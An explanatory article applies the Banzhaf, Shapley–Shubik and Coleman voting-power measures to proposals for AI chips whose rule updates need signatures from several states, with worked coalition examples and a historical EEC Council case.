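# Measuring states' power over shared AI chip signing keys with the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices

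## What would states decide when they sign rules for AI chips?

AI chips are the processors used to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of these chips, and only a few companies can make them, so governments that want some control over AI have tended to start with the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Some researchers would go further and build rules into the chips themselves, so that a chip would slow down or stop if its owner tried to run a forbidden computation.

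The rules built into AI chips need a way to change, because AI changes quickly and any first set of rules will contain mistakes. If several states share control, one proposal is for chips to accept new rules only when enough of those states have cryptographically signed them. Each signature then works as a vote for the new rules. Political scientists and game theorists have studied such votes since the mid-twentieth century, and their two standard measures of how much influence a voting rule gives each member are the Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index.

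### How a chip checks an update

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device underneath the programs a user sees. It is harder to replace than ordinary software, which anyone who controls a computer can change. A device with Secure Boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025).

The signature depends on a pair of very large numbers, or keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into the device. To sign an update, the manufacturer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. When the update arrives, the device computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If it does not match, the device discards the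 update. Many devices also have rollback protection, which blocks any version older than the one installed, so owners cannot return to an earlier one.

Nvidia's H100 already has keys fused into it at manufacture and verifies signed firmware every time it starts, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware.

The signature check verifies only who signed the firmware, so a chip will run a harmful update if the signature is valid. If the firmware determines which computations the chip performs, then the holder of the private key controls them and the chip's owner does not. Today the manufacturer normally holds that key. An attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes make a false signature pass by disturbing the voltage at the exact moment of the check, so any scheme that relies on signed rules also has to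 protect the hardware.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A three-part study from April 2025, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, sets out how states might share the power to sign rules for AI chips. It covers the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), an idea that began with the researcher David Dalrymple. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* described the goal as "genuinely multilateral control over frontier AI technology".

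*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device in which a second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

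The guarantee processor can produce trustworthy records of what the chip has done, and it can also enforce a ruleset. A rule might block the training of any model above some amount of computation unless the model passes safety checks, or stop a chip that cannot prove it is near an approved location. Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the ruleset, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

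Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes what such a quorum would sign. It would sign new rulesets, and each update would carry an expiry date, perhaps three months away, after which the device locks unless its owner has installed something newer. Without an expiry date, an owner could keep an old, permissive ruleset by never updating. Because negotiations sometimes fail, states would also need to be able to sign an extension, which keeps the current rules in force for another period.

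States could vote on the voting rule as well. In the technical volume, Petrie and Aarne point out that an update could change the list of signers or the number of votes that later updates need. They also suggest requiring a supermajority for some matters, such as an update to the whole system, and a smaller majority for others, such as changing one parameter within a fixed range.

A failed vote in a parliament usually leaves the existing law in place, but a failed vote on these chips would eventually shut down every device unless the current rules are extended. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could secretly find a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then withhold its signature to disable everyone else's. They propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules, but each choice of fraction has a drawback. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly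 agree to stricter rules and quietly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If extension takes a majority of three approvers, two of them can refuse together and make demands of the third.

A licence to operate could follow a different rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a set of major states might be enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree to switch it off. A state could therefore be decisive for one kind of signature and nearly irrelevant for another, so an analyst has to calculate its power separately for each.

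### Two ways to share the authority

In Aarne and Petrie's basic case, a small set of approvers must all sign each new ruleset. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and the factory would load their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Any approver can therefore block a change. Aarne and Petrie see this as protection against abuse, because a rule passes only when there is real international agreement about a risk, and no faction can use the chips to pursue its own politics.

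The drawback of this protection is that the approver least worried about a danger decides whether the chips guard against it, and a larger set of approvers is more likely to include one that is hardly worried at all. Adding approvers also slows the talks. But if the set is kept small, the states left out have little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver.

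The alternative is a vote in which an update needs at least *k* of the *n* total votes. States may hold different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think even some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to bargain for a vote. A state could in principle divide its votes among several independent representatives, but its government would have an incentive to make them all vote the same way.

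Petrie and Aarne give a short program for the simplest version. It computes the update's fingerprint, skips signatures from parties not on the list and repeat signatures from the same party, checks each remaining signature against that party's public key, and approves the update once it has counted *k* valid signers. The program counts every signer once, so it would need to be extended to handle unequal votes.

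Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept a system in which they could be outvoted. If a state cannot block new rules by itself, the others could combine to pass a rule that throttles a type of chip or model that only that state uses heavily. They might do this out of political hostility or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. No known mechanism guarantees that rules will be neutral. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs *n* − *k* votes to be safe (the exact number is *n* − *k* + 1), and they expect every major state to negotiate for that many. The result would be an approver system in practice, even if the treaty called it something else.

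They also give an argument for letting a supermajority bind a single state. An agreement might be meant to stop one country from gaining overwhelming power through AI, and it would fail if that country had a veto. States might accept the risk of being outvoted if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would need restraining.

That condition looks hard to meet. A country that is home to the leading AI developers can probably guess that the others would want to restrain it. Still, a veto disadvantages every state that does not hold it. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which one state discovers a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign any change to the ruleset, and so becomes the only state the rules do not bind. They think this possibility alone could make a binding ruleset unacceptable to important states.

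A fallback might soften the choice between being outvoted and being blocked. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, a chip could still perform small computations after its rules expired. An outvoted state could then decline the new rules and lose only part of its computing power. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build in early versions, and doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

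### Weights, thresholds and a three-state example

Both arrangements are what mathematicians call weighted majority games. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which each player has a weight, a set of players who vote in favour is a coalition, and a coalition wins if its combined weight reaches a fixed quota. For a chip key, the players are the *holders*, the states or groups of states that each control one share of the signing authority. A holder's *weight* is its number of votes. The quota is the *threshold*, the combined weight a valid signature needs, and a *winning coalition* is any set of holders that can together produce a valid signature. The approver system is the special case in which the threshold equals the total weight of all holders.

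In this invented example, three states share a key and split ten votes between them. State A has five, B has four and C has one.

| Threshold | Winning coalitions | Veto holders | Powerless holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 votes (simple majority) | A+B, A+C, A+B+C | A | none |
| 7 votes (at least two-thirds) | A+B, A+B+C | A and B | C |
| 10 votes (everyone signs) | A+B+C | A, B and C | none |

A *veto holder* is a holder without whom no coalition wins. With a threshold of six, A is a veto holder because B and C together have only five votes. A still needs either B or C to win, so B, with four votes, has the same power as C, with one.

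With a threshold of seven votes, A and B must both sign, and their signatures are enough. C's choice never changes the outcome. A member of a winning coalition is *critical* if the coalition would stop winning without it. A holder that is never critical, like C here, is a *powerless holder*, whatever its weight. If C's diplomats had bargained for a tenth of the votes under this threshold, they would have gained no influence over decisions. Thresholds of eight and nine give the same result. With a threshold of ten, C can block any decision, just as A can.

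C had one vote in ten throughout, but depending on the threshold, that vote gave it as much power as four votes, no power at all, or a veto. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) notes that a player's power in a weighted voting game does not simply follow its weight. A state offered a share of a chip key therefore has to work out how much power the share would give it under the accompanying threshold. Both indices measure this power. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions in which a holder is critical, and the Shapley–Shubik index counts the signing orders in which the holder's signature completes the threshold.

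### How far such schemes have got

Nobody has built a chip key that states share. Ansari rates each mechanism in his review on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He places FlexHEG one step above the bottom, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. He gives the lowest rating to a closely related mechanism, multi-party cryptographic control of training runs, in which a large run begins only after all or most of the parties have signed. The open problems he lists include how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them does not respond. He also finds that researchers have suggested spreading authority over remote chip shutdown across several jurisdictions but have not designed such an arrangement in detail. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy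 proposals that engineers could not yet build.

Even the proposers expect deployment to take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace ordinary chips in frontier development after a manufacturer begins serious work. Adding parts to existing chips, or changing only their firmware, might take two to four years if integration is straightforward.

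Political interest exists, but mostly as ideas. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, names FlexHEG in its *AI Standards for Global Impact* and describes updating chip rules through a secure multilateral channel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that verification inside chips would give countries with export controls a more precise tool than an embargo, in response to the objection that leading AI nations have no reason to accept such verification.

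The legislation closest to passing is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that no foreign state would sign, so there is no division of voting power between states to measure. It would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who cosponsors the bill says Nvidia privately told him they could be done. Supporters hope to attach the bill to the annual defence act.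 On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip-export measures that committee members want in that act, as Political Wire reported in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

No published study appears to have calculated either power index for a shared AI chip key. Aarne and Petrie's formal model has only two players and concerns whether either would abandon the agreement, so it cannot show how power divides among many holders. The nearest applied work, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), uses the Banzhaf index to study where to set the threshold for the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund. Since no state has yet negotiated a share of a chip key, any calculation has to start from assumed weights, like the ten votes above.

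## How do the two indices measure a holder's power?

To calculate a holder's power over a shared chip key, an analyst first needs a list of every coalition whose signatures would satisfy the rule. Game theorists call this list a *simple voting game*. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, define it by three conditions. Every coalition either wins or loses. A winning coalition still wins if more members join. The coalition with no members loses, and the coalition of all holders wins. For any coalition *S*, *v*(*S*) is 1 if *S* wins and 0 if it loses.

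The list usually comes from weights and a threshold, but some rules can't be written that way. Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) gives two examples, the EU Council's qualified majority and the procedure for amending Canada's constitution. Both indices need only the list, so they would also work for a chip key with two separate requirements, such as a minimum number of states and a minimum share of the world's AI chips.

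### Counting swings and counting orders

Lionel Penrose, a psychiatrist, published the first scientific measure of voting power in 1946. He reasoned that a powerful voter ends up on the winning side more often than luck would explain. Other researchers then overlooked his work for decades, as *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) recounts. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented the idea in 1965. The US Supreme Court had ruled that each person's vote should count as equally as possible, and Banzhaf wanted to show what was wrong with using weighted votes to comply.

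The measure counts swings, the cases in which a holder is critical. For a holder *i*, the formula is:

ψᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of holders, *S* is a coalition that does not include *i*, and *S* ∪ {*i*} is the same coalition after *i* joins. Σ adds up the bracket over every such *S*. The bracket is 1 if *i*'s signature turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of *i*'s swings. Dividing the sum by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of coalitions without *i*, gives the *swing probability*, which is the chance that *i* is critical if every other holder decides by tossing a coin.

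The *Banzhaf index* instead divides *i*'s swings by the total number of swings of all holders, so the holders' indices add up to 1.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik took another route in 1954. Shapley had worked out a method for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the people who produced them, and the two men applied it to committees. Their index considers holders who sign one after another. The *pivotal* holder is the one whose signature first satisfies the rule, and the *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all signing orders in which a holder is pivotal:

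φᵢ = Σ [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *s* is the number of holders in *S*, and the exclamation mark means factorial. For example, 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, the number of orders in which three holders can sign. The first bracket is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* sign before *i* does.

Both formulas add up the same swings, but the Shapley–Shubik formula weights them unequally. According to Napel, when there are five holders, a swing has a weight of 1/5 if none or all of the others have already signed, and 1/30 if two have.

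### A committee with weights 4, 2 and 1

Petróczy and Csató use a small committee that is easy to work through by hand. Member A has four votes, B has two and C has one. With a threshold of five, the eight possible coalitions are:

| Coalition | Combined weight | Result | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | loses | |
| C | 1 | loses | |
| B | 2 | loses | |
| B+C | 3 | loses | |
| A | 4 | loses | |
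| A+C | 5 | wins | A and C |
| A+B | 6 | wins | A and B |
| A+B+C | 7 | wins | A |

A has three swings, and B and C have one each. The Banzhaf index divides each holder's swings by the total of five, which gives 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. Dividing each holder's swings by 2², or four, gives the swing probabilities, which are 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the three members can sign in six orders:

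| Order | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 6, 7 | B |
| A, C, B | 4, 5, 7 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, 6, 7 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 3, 7 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 5, 7 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 3, 7 | A |

A is pivotal in four orders out of six, so its index is 2/3. B and C have 1/6 each.

A quicker way to count a holder's swings is to double the number of winning coalitions that contain it and subtract the total number of winning coalitions. A belongs to all three winning coalitions, so it has 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 swings. B belongs to two, so it has 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. This works because every winning coalition without B still wins when B joins, so the winning coalitions with B outnumber those without B by the number that would lose if B left.

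Petróczy and Csató publish the Shapley–Shubik values and the proportion of winning coalitions for each threshold from three to seven. The Banzhaf values below come from counting swings as above.

| Threshold | Shapley–Shubik index (A, B, C) | Banzhaf index (A, B, C) | Coalitions that win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 37.5% |
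| 6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 25% |
| 7 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 12.5% |

With a threshold of four, A can sign alone and nobody can sign without it, so it has all the power. With a threshold of seven, all three must sign, so they have equal power. C has half as many votes as B but the same power at every threshold except six.

The key in the previous section, whose holders have five, four and one votes, has the same winning coalitions at a threshold of six as this committee has at a threshold of five. Its indices are therefore the same, and its largest holder has half of the votes but 3/5 of the swings.

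Penrose found that the probability of a holder getting the result it wants is one half plus half its swing probability. At a threshold of five, this is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B. A powerless holder still gets the result it wants half the time, by luck.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, describe a way to price a vote. An outsider who knows the voting rule but nothing about the voters will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails. To control one member's vote, the outsider should pay at most that member's swing probability times £1 million. At a threshold of five, B's vote would be worth up to £250,000 and A's up to £750,000.

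### Why a share of the total can mislead

The holders' scores on each index add up to 1, so they show how much power each holder has relative to the others under one rule, but not how much power the rule gives each holder in absolute terms.

Suppose three equal approvers share a chip key. Each has an index of 1/3 whether all three must sign or any two are enough. But if all three must sign, an approver's signature matters only when both of the others sign, which happens in one case out of four. If two are enough, it matters whenever the other two disagree, which happens in two cases out of four. Felsenthal and Machover point out that each voter is therefore twice as powerful under majority rule as under unanimity, with a swing probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4.

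A holder's Banzhaf index can even fall when its swing probability rises. Felsenthal and Machover compare a rule under which three voters must all agree with one under which any three of four are enough. If a chip key changed from the first rule to the second because a fourth state joined, each original holder's Banzhaf index would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, while its swing probability would rise from 1/4 to 3/8. Felsenthal and Machover say that researchers often mistook a lower index for a loss of power, as they did themselves in some of their early work.

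A government might still object to the change because it loses the veto it had under the first rule. The swing probability combines a state's ability to stop rules it dislikes with its ability to get rules it wants, and the state may value these very differently.

### The power to prevent and the power to initiate

The American sociologist James Coleman separated these abilities in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). He counted each set of voters once, regardless of the order of voting, and so arrived at a measure related to Penrose's, apparently without knowing of Penrose or Banzhaf. Later researchers usually cite the version he published in 1971.

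Coleman's *power to prevent* is the chance that a holder is critical, given that a proposal passes. It equals the holder's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, and is always 1 for a veto holder. His *power to initiate* is the chance that a holder could have changed the result, given that a proposal fails, and equals the same swings divided by the number of losing coalitions. When the fourth state joins the key, each original holder's power to prevent falls from 1 to 3/5, and its power to initiate rises from 1/7 to 3/11.

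His third measure describes the whole body. He called it the power of a collectivity to act, and Petróczy and Csató call it *decisiveness*. It is the fraction of all possible coalitions that win, as in the last column of the 4-2-1 table. For three equal holders, Coleman's formulas give these values:

| Signatures needed | Either index | Swing probability | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Decisiveness |
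|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 2 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/8 |

Aarne and Petrie's proposals include the two extreme rules, unanimity for new rulesets and a single signature for a licence to operate. Both indices and the swing probability are the same under these two rules. Only Coleman's measures reflect that each state can block everything under unanimity but almost nothing when one signature is enough.

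The same thing happens with unequal weights. In the 4-2-1 committee, A's index is the same at thresholds of three and five. At three, A can pass a proposal alone but cannot stop B and C from passing one together. At five, A can block any proposal but needs B or C to pass one.

When everyone must sign, each additional holder halves decisiveness, which is 1/8 with three holders, 1/32 with five and 1/1,024 with ten. Coleman found that the original rules of the UN Security Council left it almost unable to act, and that enlarging it made this worse. The EU Council's decisiveness is 13.2 per cent, according to Petróczy and Csató, who do not assume that higher is better. Decisions may be less stable if many different coalitions can win.

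These percentages are useful for comparing rules, which matters more than usual for a chip key because deadlock could eventually lock the chips. They do not forecast how often states would agree, since diplomats normally negotiate until a proposal has enough support.

### When the two indices disagree

In small committees the two indices are often close. For five members with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a threshold of 51, Napel reports that the largest member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 9/20 (45 per cent) and a Banzhaf index of 11/25 (44 per cent). The two indices never rank members in opposite orders in a game with weights and a threshold, though they can under more complicated rules. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) reports a rare case of different rankings in an enlarged EU Council.

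The mathematician Philip Straffin explained the difference in size in 1977. Both measures give a holder's chance of being critical, but under different assumptions about the other voters. Suppose each holder signs a given proposal with some probability *p*. Under Straffin's *independence* assumption, each holder's *p* is a separate random number between 0 and 1, and a holder's chance of being critical equals its swing probability. Under his *homogeneity* assumption, all holders share one random *p*, so some proposals appeal to all of them and others to none, and a holder's chance of being critical equals its Shapley–Shubik index.

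If three approvers must all sign, one of them is critical when the other two sign. Under independence, the chance of this is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under homogeneity it is *p*², which averages 1/3 over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. The chance is higher under homogeneity because a shared *p* makes the other two more likely to sign together. It also makes them less likely to disagree. Under a two-of-three rule, an approver is critical only when the other two disagree, so the chance falls from 1/2 under independence to 1/3 under homogeneity.

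Petróczy and Csató prefer homogeneity for the EU Council, because a bill that some countries support is more likely to appeal to the rest. States that share a chip key might behave similarly after a serious AI accident, when every government would be more willing to sign stricter rules. Felsenthal and Machover object that homogeneity makes voters act like clones. They think a measure of *a priori* power, which comes from the voting rule alone, should assume nothing about what voters have in common. Neither assumption fits states that divide into rival alliances.

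Critics have also called the approach useless because no government votes at random. Felsenthal and Machover agree that these measures cannot predict a particular vote, but defend them as tools for designing a rule that will outlast current governments and disputes. That defence suits a chip key fairly well, since its designers cannot know which AI systems its holders will be regulating in ten years. It would be weaker for a key meant to last only a year or two among states whose positions everyone knows.

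The two indices differ greatly when one large member faces many small ones. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* gives figures for a case where one member has 20 per cent of the votes, small members split the rest equally, and the threshold is 50 per cent.

| Number of small members | Large member's Banzhaf index | Large member's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.67% | 25.49% |
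| 100 | 74.40% | 24.75% |
| 200 | 97.74% | 24.88% |
| 300 | 99.89% | 24.92% |

As the number of small members grows, the large member's Banzhaf index approaches 1 and its Shapley–Shubik index approaches 1/4. If 100 small members each vote by coin toss, their combined support will usually be close to 40 per cent of all votes, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The large member is critical whenever that support is at least 30 per cent but below 50, which happens about 99 per cent of the time. A small member is critical only when the others' combined votes fall almost exactly at the threshold, which becomes extremely rare.

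In a random signing order, by contrast, the large member is equally likely to come at any point. It is pivotal if the small members ahead of it hold between 30 and 50 per cent of the votes. That range covers 20 of the 80 percentage points that the small members hold in total, so the large member is pivotal with probability 1/4.

A Banzhaf index near 1 therefore depends on hundreds of states deciding independently. If the small states tended to vote alike, their support would often be far from 40 per cent, and the large state's vote would often not change the result. Some evidence from companies supports the higher figure. Felsenthal and Machover cite work by Dennis Leech on large corporations with a few big shareholders and many tiny ones, where the Banzhaf index matched expert judgements of the big shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did. Shareholders may be a poor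 guide to states, though, because most small shareholders have little reason to coordinate. A key with five or ten holders would also be far from the extreme case of one large state and hundreds of small ones.

### Which index suits a signing decision?

The two indices also began from different ideas of voting power. Penrose and Banzhaf meant influence over whether a proposal passes. Shapley and Shubik's index comes from a theory about dividing a fixed prize among the winners, and Shapley wrote that in voting "the acquisition of power is the payoff". Coleman thought this fitted only unusual cases, such as a party convention whose winning candidate has jobs to hand out. Normally a group votes on an action that affects everyone, and the winners cannot divide its consequences among themselves.

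A signed ruleset is an action of this kind because it would apply to chips in every participating state, including those that refused to sign. There would be no prize to divide unless the agreement also distributed something in fixed supply, such as permits for a limited number of large training runs.

The prize view also fits poorly with rules that let two separate coalitions win at once. If any one state can extend a chip's licence, two states can each do it alone, but they cannot both be the sole winner of one prize. Felsenthal and Machover note that such rules make no sense in the theory behind the Shapley–Shubik index, although real bodies can use them.

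The case for the Shapley–Shubik index is stronger while states are still negotiating the text. Napel describes supporters joining one by one, with the most enthusiastic first. The pivotal member is the least enthusiastic of those whose support the proposal needs, so it can demand concessions on unsettled details. A similar argument applies if states are choosing a number, such as the amount of computation above which a chip must require a safety check. Suppose each state's preferred limit is drawn independently from the same range of possibilities. Every ordering of the states from strictest to most permissive is then equally likely, and a state's Shapley–Shubik index is its chance of being in the pivotal position.

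*On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) reviews the objections to interpreting the index through random voting orders. Votes may be secret or simultaneous, some voters may never agree, and voters who can see each other may compete to sign at the decisive moment. Secrecy is less of a problem for a key that uses separate signatures, because anyone with the public keys can check who signed. But a chip that counts valid signatures would reach the same result whatever order they arrived in.

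Haimanko nevertheless argues that the Shapley–Shubik index may measure influence. He shows that when no holder has a veto, a holder's index equals the average of its indices in the games where each holder in turn is inactive. Under two-of-three, for example, a holder's index is 0 if it is inactive and 1/2 if either of the others is. The average is 1/3, which is also its index in the full game. Its swing probability also averages 1/3 but is 1/2 in the full game. The index's averaging property is attractive for a key whose holders might stop responding, but it does not apply to the basic approver system, in which every holder has a veto.

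For a yes-or-no decision on a finished ruleset, the swing probability is the better measure, used with Coleman's powers to prevent and to initiate. The swing probability does not assume that the holders are dividing a prize, and it changes when the rule gives everyone more or less influence. The Shapley–Shubik index is more useful for estimating who could extract concessions before the decision. A state's negotiators would probably want both, since most of the bargaining would happen before anyone signed.

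### Calculating the indices

A computer can check every coalition when a key has few holders. Twenty holders can form 1,048,576 coalitions, which take little time to check. They can sign in about 2.4 quintillion orders, but the Shapley–Shubik index can be calculated from the coalitions without listing the orders. Each additional holder doubles the number of coalitions, so checking them all is impossible for a body as large as the International Monetary Fund, which has 191 members.

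*Generating functions* shorten the work by grouping coalitions that have the same total weight. Each holder becomes a factor with its weight as the exponent. To find A's swings in the 4-2-1 committee, the analyst multiplies the factors for B and C:

(1 + *x*²)(1 + *x*) = 1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³

Each term stands for a coalition without A, and its exponent is that coalition's weight. With a threshold of five, A is critical if that coalition has between one and four votes. Three terms qualify, so A has three swings. In larger bodies, many coalitions have the same weight, and a single coefficient gives their number.

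*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* presents a faster version that multiplies all holders' factors together once, using the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying long polynomials quickly. It then divides out each holder's factor in turn instead of repeating the multiplication for each holder. For *n* holders and a threshold of *q* votes, the time to compute all Banzhaf indices grows in proportion to *n* + *q* log *q*, compared with *nq* for the best earlier methods. For the Shapley–Shubik index, it grows in proportion to *nq* log *q*, compared with *n*²*q*.

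No known method is fast for every set of weights, and very large numbers of votes can still make an exact calculation impractical. Analysts can then estimate the indices from a random sample of coalitions or orders. Published figures can also differ because their definitions differ. The 2025 algorithm divides a holder's swings by 2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹, so its Banzhaf values are half the swing probabilities given here.

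## When is a share of the key a veto, and when is it worth nothing?

An analyst can tell from the weights and the threshold alone, without computing an index, whether a holder has a veto, decides everything by itself or has no power. These results hold however often states would sign, so the dispute over coin-toss voting does not affect them.

### Three tests

Let *W* be the total weight of all holders, *q* the threshold and *w* the weight of the holder being tested. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (Aziz, 2008) defines when a holder has a veto and when it has no power, for any voting rule. With weights and a threshold, these definitions become simple arithmetic.

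A holder has a veto if all the others together cannot reach the threshold *q*. The others have *W* − *w* votes, so the holder has a veto exactly when *w* > *W* − *q*. The United States has such a veto over International Monetary Fund decisions that need 85 per cent of the votes.

A holder decides alone if it has a veto and reaches the threshold by itself (*w* ≥ *q*). When the threshold is more than half of the total, reaching it is enough, because the others must then fall short. With a low threshold, a holder can reach it and still lack a veto. For example, if any one of several approvers can extend a chip's licence, none of them can block an extension, because another can grant it.

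A holder is powerless if it is never critical. It is critical when the other signers' votes add up to at least *q* − *w* but less than *q*, so we can test for power by listing every total that the other holders can form and looking for one in that range. Aziz proves that, equivalently, a holder is powerless exactly when it belongs to no *minimal* winning coalition, meaning one that would lose if any one member left.

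The first two tests take one subtraction each. The third can be slow for a large body, but a key with ten holders has only 512 coalitions to check per holder. Even that check is unnecessary if the veto holders can reach the threshold together. Everyone else is then powerless, because every winning coalition already contains all the veto holders.

### One vote short of a veto

With *n* votes in total and a threshold of *k*, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to have a veto, one more than Aarne and Petrie say. If there are ten votes and the threshold is seven, a state with three votes has no veto, because the other seven votes are enough to meet the threshold. It would need four votes, which would leave the others with only six.

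The error depends on the words "at least". In *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) define a winning coalition as one whose weight exceeds the threshold, which they think is more common in practice. If a treaty required more than seven votes, three votes would indeed block. But a chip that approves an update at the *k*-th valid signature applies the "at least" rule, so a treaty that uses "more than" would give some states a veto that the chips do not enforce.

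Suppose three states each negotiate for three of the ten votes, mistakenly believing that this gives them a veto, and leave the last vote to a fourth state. None of them has a veto, because any three of the four states can pass a rule. The states with three votes therefore have no more power than the state with one.

Real vetoes use up votes quickly. If three states each want a veto and there are 100 votes, 33 votes each are enough as long as the threshold is at least 68. That leaves one vote for everyone else, and it is worthless. If every major state insists on a veto, smaller states could easily end up with worthless votes.

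### Blocking together

A *blocking coalition* is a set of holders whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. Aziz defines it as a coalition whose complement, the set of all other holders, loses. In a weighted vote, its members need a combined weight of more than *W* − *q*, just as a single veto holder does. Here are three ways to divide ten votes with a threshold of seven:

| Votes | Veto holders | Smallest blocking coalitions | Powerless holders |
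|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | none | any two holders | none |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | the holder with 4 | 4 alone; 3 with 2; 3 with 1 | none |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | both holders with 4 | either 4 alone | both holders with 1 |

No single state has a veto under the first allocation, but any two can block every new ruleset by agreeing not to sign. If extensions of the current ruleset also needed their signatures, the two could eventually lock the chips by refusing to sign those as well.

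Whether that is a defect depends on what the pair wants. Aarne and Petrie mention, as a possible argument in its favour, that a group able to withhold an extension could use the threat to obtain stricter safety rules or a fairer division of AI's benefits. They also consider accepting a full veto over the industry, on the grounds that AI development with global consequences should need every major party's consent. But a pair with worse aims could also threaten to withhold an extension, because the voting rule doesn't take aims into account.

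### Luxembourg, 1958–1972

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, began in 1958 with six members. In its Council of Ministers, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. De Raaij and colleagues call this "a textbook design failure", because Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

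Luxembourg was critical only if the other signers had exactly 11 votes. Every other country had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11. Luxembourg's vote was not enough if they had 10 or fewer, and they did not need it if they had 12 or more.

Blocking a decision took six votes, so no single country had a veto. A large country could block with any partner except Luxembourg, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could not block even together. Counting swings gives each large country a Banzhaf index of 5/21, or about 24 per cent, and Belgium and the Netherlands 1/7 each.

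With a threshold of 13, France, West Germany and Italy would have needed one more signer, and any of the three smaller countries would have been enough. Two large countries would have needed all three smaller ones. Luxembourg would therefore have had the same power as Belgium, despite having half as many votes.

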